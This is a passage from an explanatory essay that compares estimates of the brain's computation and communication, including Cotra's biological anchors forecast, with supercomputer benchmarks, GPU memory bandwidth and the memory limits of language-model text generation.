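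Moravec's estimate is more independent than the TEPS figure because it does not depend on counts of synapses or spikes. It falls inside Carlsmith's range, and this supports the range better than the TEPS figure does, although Moravec's scaling by volume could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Cotra: from running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting hardware that could run a brain's worth of computation. Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as "biological anchors", asks when someone could afford to train such a system. The main version works like this:

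1. Start with the FLOP/s needed to run a system as capable as a brain, and adjust for how efficient machines are compared with brains.
2. Estimate how much experience the system needs in training: the number of examples multiplied by the length of each. For a skill such as long-term planning, a single example might last weeks or years.
3. Multiply the two to get the training compute, in total FLOP.
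4. Project the largest training run that anyone will pay for, using trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. The forecast date is the year in which it reaches the requirement.

Suppose the system runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^12 examples. Training takes 10^27 FLOP if each example lasts one second, 3.6 × 10^30 if each lasts an hour, and 3 × 10^34 if each lasts a year. Uncertainty about the length of the examples can be larger than all of Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain.

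Cotra averaged several such anchors, weighting them by how plausible she found them. One anchor counted the computation in all animals' brains over the whole of evolution, instead of the computation needed to run one brain. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the 2020 result was a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. "Transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

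By February 2026 even that looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that month, traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. She had assumed about 30 percent improvement a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be slower. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task.

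Combined with spending and hardware prices, the forecast implied that effective training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The retrospective puts the total growth required at twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra's full model does not hold the rates constant, but this calculation shows how much the forecast date depended on them. An error in the brain estimate matters less. If the estimate is ten times too low, training takes at least ten times as much compute, which at the faster rate delays the date by about a year, or two if the amount of training data has to grow in proportion.

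Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who criticizes Cotra's adjustment for efficiency. Cotra estimated that a machine would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, using reference points that included dialysis machines compared with kidneys and solar panels compared with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons give no information about the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

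Cotra's requirements can be compared with training figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 FLOP to train. This total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only most of the models.

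A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra's requirement was twelve orders of magnitude higher, or about 10^35 FLOP, which is a billion times Anthropic's figure of 10^26.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Cotra's assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020, which is still a million times less than Cotra's number. Either these models are a long way from transformative AI or the requirement was much too high, and we cannot tell which from the amount of compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish takes the figures as evidence that compute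 tracks AI progress less closely than outsiders expected.

### Comparing the dates

The dates in these forecasts are for different events and prices. Moravec's is for a $1,000 machine, while $100 an hour over five years would pay for a $4.4 million machine. If prices fall tenfold every four years, any given hardware will reach $4.4 million about 15 years before it reaches $1,000.

In 2015 Grace compared the hardware forecasts by estimating when each author's brain-equivalent would cost $100 an hour. Hardware matching Moravec's estimate had already reached that price, and hardware matching Kurzweil's would reach it in about four years. The dates for Sandberg and Bostrom's emulations ranged from around then to some thirty years later. The TEPS date of 2022 to 2029 was later than Moravec's and Kurzweil's, but Grace thought all the dates were "pretty close together" and concluded that human-level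 hardware was probably near, if it had not already arrived.

The closeness of the dates is weaker support than it seems, because estimates that share a steep price trend will give similar dates even if they disagree badly about the brain. Kurzweil's estimate of the computation the brain needs is 200 times Moravec's, but if the price of computation falls tenfold every four years, their dates differ by only nine years. The thirty-year span for emulation also resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for supercomputers, 2019 to 2044, but their dates for commodity hardware, 2042 to 2087, would have put emulation decades after the TEPS date.

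| Estimate | Requirement | Date given by its author | Event dated | $100 an hour, as judged in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions/s | 2020s | $1,000 machine | already past |
| Kurzweil, early 1990s | 2 × 10^16 calculations/s | 2012 | personal "neural computer" | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s | 2019–2044 or 2042–2087 | $1 million computer for emulation | about 2019 to about 2049 |
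| AI Impacts, 2015 | 18–640 trillion TEPS | 2022–2029 | $100 an hour | 2022–2029 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s | none | none | not yet published |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 10^35 FLOP of training, with 2020 algorithms | 2052 (2040 in her 2022 update) | even odds of transformative AI | not yet published |

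## Whether communication is the limiting resource

Matching the brain's TEPS matters only if a brain-equivalent computer would run short of communication before it ran short of anything else. AI Impacts suspected that it would, and its argument can be laid out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain spends a large share of its resources on communication, which suggests that communication limits what it can do.
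2. Communication also limits large computers that do similar work.
3. So communication will probably limit a computer that performs as well as a brain.

### What the brain spends

The evidence that the brain devotes a lot of its resources to communication is mostly about energy. AI Impacts started from Lennie's 2003 energy budget. Spikes and the resting voltage that neurons maintain between them use around 40 percent of the brain's energy, and about 30 percent of the energy used for spikes goes to axons. AI Impacts concluded that communication uses at least a tenth of the brain's energy.

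Communication's share of the energy could be much larger, depending on how we classify synapses. Carlsmith cites a 2012 energy budget for the cortex in which spikes take 16 percent, resting voltages 15 percent and synapses 44 percent. A synapse both passes a signal on, which is communication, and scales it by a weight, which is computation. Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, thinks the distinction blurs over very short distances. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records his view that even a multiplication inside a chip is in some sense mostly communication.

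The brain's heavy use of energy for communication also doesn't show that communication is its main constraint. AI Impacts reasons that evolution would have put the resources elsewhere if extra communication weren't valuable, but the same reasoning applies to everything else the brain uses energy for. If evolution allocated energy well, a little more would help about equally wherever it went, and the brain would be short of both communication and computation.

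### What limits large computers

AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect communication to become harder as computers grow. Linking every pair of processors directly takes 45 links for ten processors and 4,950 for a hundred, so ten times as many processors need 110 times as many links. Real machines share links through switches, which reduces wiring but delays messages that need the same link at the same time.

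Measurements support the premise for some tasks and contradict it for others. The table takes its scores from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and its shares of peak speed from the HPCG ranking.

| Computer | Linpack, petaFLOP/s | Share of peak | HPCG, petaFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 66% | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 82% | 16.0 | 3.0% |

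Frontier does three times as much arithmetic per second as Fugaku on Linpack, yet it is slower on HPCG, which reuses each number little. Communication therefore limits these machines on HPCG but not on Linpack. Simulating spikes is like HPCG, because when a spike arrives, the program uses each synaptic weight for only a few operations before it needs a different one.

### A different architecture

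AI Impacts conceded that its conclusion does not follow strongly, since "a different kind of architecture might be bottlenecked by different factors." Communication could therefore limit a computer more or less than it limits the brain.

The brain stores each synaptic weight at the synapse that uses it. An ordinary computer stores its numbers in memory and moves them to the arithmetic units for each use, so a computer running the brain's algorithm would have to move weights that the brain leaves in place.

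A computer that used a different method might need much less communication than the brain. The visual cortex needs separate synapses to detect edges in each part of the visual field. A vision program can store one edge detector, fetch it once and apply it to the whole image. It does as much arithmetic as it would with thousands of separate detectors, but it fetches far fewer numbers.

### Counting bytes instead of edges

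Carlsmith's report includes a brief "communication method", which uses the brain's communication as evidence about its computation. The figures come from Christiano, and Carlsmith stresses that he has not vetted them.

Christiano allows about 10 bits per spike, assuming that neurons fire about once a second and that timing matters to the millisecond. About 10^8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, so they carry about 10^9 bits, or 1.25 × 10^8 bytes, per second. Christiano puts all long-distance traffic at up to 10^9 bytes per second. For shorter distances, over which each neuron can reach about 10 million others, he gives 10^11 bytes per second, roughly what 10^11 neurons would send at 10 bits per second each.

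He compared these figures with NVIDIA's V100, the $10,000 graphics chip that Carlsmith used as a reference. The V100 can exchange 3 × 10^11 bytes per second with other chips, 300 times the brain's long-distance figure. It can read 10^12 bytes per second from its own memory, ten times the short-distance figure.

By this measure, one V100 exceeds a brain. Measured in TEPS, a brain equals 360 to 12,800 of the newer H100 chips, at the rate NVIDIA reached in its record run. Both comparisons count the same spikes, but Christiano counts each spike once, when it leaves the neuron, while the TEPS estimate counts it once at every synapse it reaches, or 1,800 to 3,200 synapses per neuron using AI Impacts' figures.

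A computer can send fewer messages than there are edges when many of a neuron's targets are stored on the same chip. Suppose a neuron has 2,000 outgoing synapses, all onto neurons on one distant chip. The computer sends that chip one message for all 2,000 edges, and the chip looks up the targets in its own memory. If the targets are on 2,000 different chips, the network has to carry 2,000 messages, the same as the number of edges. How far the two counts differ in practice depends on how local the brain's wiring is and how well a programmer can divide it among chips.

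Each message also has to be longer than 10 bits, because a message on a shared network has to include the sender's address, and an address for one of 10^11 neurons takes another 37 bits. The brain doesn't need these extra bits because each axon carries signals from only one neuron.

Sending one message per spike reduces the traffic between chips but not the traffic inside them, because the receiving chip still has to read 2,000 weights for each message. At one byte per weight, 18 to 640 trillion spikes through synapses per second require reading 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 bytes per second, which is the full memory bandwidth of 18 to 640 V100s. Christiano's comparison leaves this out because the brain never has to fetch its weights. For an emulation on ordinary chips, his byte count is therefore a fair guide to network traffic, but the number of edges traversed is a better guide to traffic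 between memory and processor.

### From communication to computation

Christiano gives some weight to the idea that if two computers are comparable in communication, and we know nothing else about them, our best guess should be that they are comparable in computation too. Carlsmith compares this to expecting two cooks who make equally good cheesecake crusts to make equally good fillings. Since the V100 at least matches the brain in communication, by this reasoning the brain's computation would be at most about the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

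The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, as Carlsmith points out, since each V100 holds 3 × 10^10 bytes. A cluster of that size performs 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the same kind of inference, based on memory, gives an answer thousands of times higher. Power use complicates the comparison further, since one V100 draws 300 watts and a brain draws 20.

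The memory figure is also relevant to whether communication is the limiting resource. The table shows how many V100s a spike-by-spike emulation would need for each resource. The estimates use AI Impacts' synapse counts and firing rates, one byte per synapse, and Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

| Resource | Brain's requirement | V100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 bytes | 6,000–10,700 |
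| Reading the weights | 1.8 × 10^13 – 6.4 × 10^14 bytes/s | 18–640 |
| Arithmetic | 1.8 × 10^13 – 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 0.2–640 |

On these figures, storage is a much tighter limit than communication. A cluster large enough to hold the weights has at least ten times the memory bandwidth needed to read them. That margin could disappear in practice, because memory delivers data in blocks, and a program that uses only one byte from each block wastes the rest. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would also need more bandwidth than the cluster has, since a V100 takes 0.03 seconds to read its whole memory once.

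Brains and computer chips both have to divide energy and space between communication and computation, and Christiano thinks a roughly even split is reasonable under a wide range of assumptions. If the brain performed the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with as little communication as he estimates, evolution would apparently have produced a better brain by shifting resources from computation to communication. Even if the brain does have that much computation, a computer with more communication might match its overall performance with far fewer FLOP/s.

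Christiano himself raised the difficulty that engineers have not kept to one ratio of computation to communication. Traditional processors did less computation per unit of communication than the graphics chips now used for AI. Applying the older ratio to the brain would give a very low estimate of its computation.

### Converting TEPS into FLOP/s

AI Impacts made a similar inference from supercomputers. In the eight machines it compared, TEPS was roughly proportional to FLOP/s, at 1 to 2 GTEPS per teraFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s), with a median of 1.9. AI Impacts calculated that if the brain has the same ratio, its 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS correspond to 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar.

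Later computers do not have that ratio either. The ratios below are scores from a recent Graph500 list divided by the Linpack scores in TOP500's June 2026 ranking.

| Source of the ratio | GTEPS | Linpack, teraFLOP/s | GTEPS per teraFLOP/s | Brain, converted to FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machines (AI Impacts) | – | – | 1.9 | 9 × 10^15 – 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 442,010 | 0.46 | 4 × 10^16 – 1.4 × 10^18 |
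| Aurora (US) | 69,373 | 1,012,000 | 0.07 | 2.6 × 10^17 – 9 × 10^18 |
| Frontier | 29,655 | 1,353,000 | 0.02 | 8 × 10^17 – 3 × 10^19 |

The converted estimate rises almost ninetyfold from the first row to the last, although the brain is the same throughout. The top of Frontier's range is also hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers its cells, per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

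Some of the fall in the ratio probably comes from software. Frontier ran a program derived from Fugaku's, and Fugaku has no graphics chips, so the program may make poor use of Frontier's. But HPCG, a different test, shows the same pattern, and manufacturers have added arithmetic faster than communication. AI Impacts chose to measure communication partly because it expected custom hardware to speed up computation more. The fall in the ratio also undermines its price forecast, which assumed that TEPS would become cheaper as fast as FLOP/s.

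The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than a synapse seems to need. On a version of the test that allows lower precision, TOP500 lists Fugaku at 2.0 exaFLOP/s and Frontier at 11.4. With those scores, the ratios fall to 0.10 and 0.003, and the brain's converted FLOP/s rise by another factor of four to eight.

### Why generating text is limited by memory

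Current AI models have the same imbalance. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, a standard model has to read all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and perform about two operations with each.

To generate each token, a V100 running a model with 10 billion two-byte parameters must read 20 gigabytes from memory, which takes 20 milliseconds at 10^12 bytes per second. The 2 × 10^10 operations per token take 0.2 milliseconds at 10^14 FLOP/s. The chip therefore produces 50 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle 99 percent of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory bandwidth would be no faster.

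The remedy is batching, which means handling many conversations together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every conversation in the batch.

| Conversations | Reading parameters | Arithmetic | Tokens/s, total | Tokens/s, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 0.2 ms | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 ms | 2 ms | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 20 ms | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 200 ms | 5,000 | 5 |

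Serving extra users takes almost no additional time for up to 100 simultaneous conversations. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit. Training and reading a user's prompt also process many tokens at once, so they make much better use of the arithmetic units than writing a reply does.

Memory usually prevents ideal batching. The model keeps intermediate results for each conversation. It can't share them between conversations and has to reread them for every token. In this example, the parameters leave about 10 gigabytes of memory free. If each conversation needs half a gigabyte, only 20 fit. Each step then requires 30 milliseconds to read memory and 4 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

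Batching could reduce the communication an AI system needs relative to a brain. Each brain has its own weights and uses them for a single train of thought. A company could run a hundred copies of one AI system in a batch with the same parameters, so the communication needed per copy could be far below what one copy needs when run alone. The price of one brain's worth of TEPS can therefore overstate what each of many copies would cost.

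### Whether a gaming card could be enough

AI researchers disagree about whether one consumer graphics card could run a system as capable as a human brain. The RTX 4090, one such card, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads 10^12 bytes per second from it.

The case for the card starts from a low estimate of the brain's activity, 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, and counts one FLOP per spike. The card can do nearly that much arithmetic, and efficient software should need less than a copy of the brain would. The second premise is that 10^14 synapses hold less than 10^14 bytes of useful information. If the brain's knowledge compresses to about 10 gigabytes, it fits on the card, which can read all of it 100 times per second.

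Critics reply that the card reaches its peak only on dense arithmetic, in which few of the numbers are zero. Neurons connect to a small fraction of their neighbors, so a dense table of the cortex's connections would be at least 90% zeros. Processing the table's 10^15 entries 100 times per second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the card's peak. A program that skips the zeros needs only 10^14 FLOP/s, but it has to fetch about a byte for each operation, or 10^14 bytes per second, which is the bandwidth of 100 cards.

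Each of these calculations is sound on its own assumptions. The critics assume a program that keeps a separate weight for every synapse, which would need more than 4,000 cards for storage alone. The optimists assume that a program can do the brain's work from a much smaller store, as the vision program does with its single edge detector. But a compact store can require a program to read more of its contents for each answer, whereas a larger, sparser one lets it read only the relevant part. If the knowledge took up 100 gigabytes instead of 10, it would need five cards. We can't determine the right size from spikes or edges, but testing what models that fit on one card can do would narrow it down.
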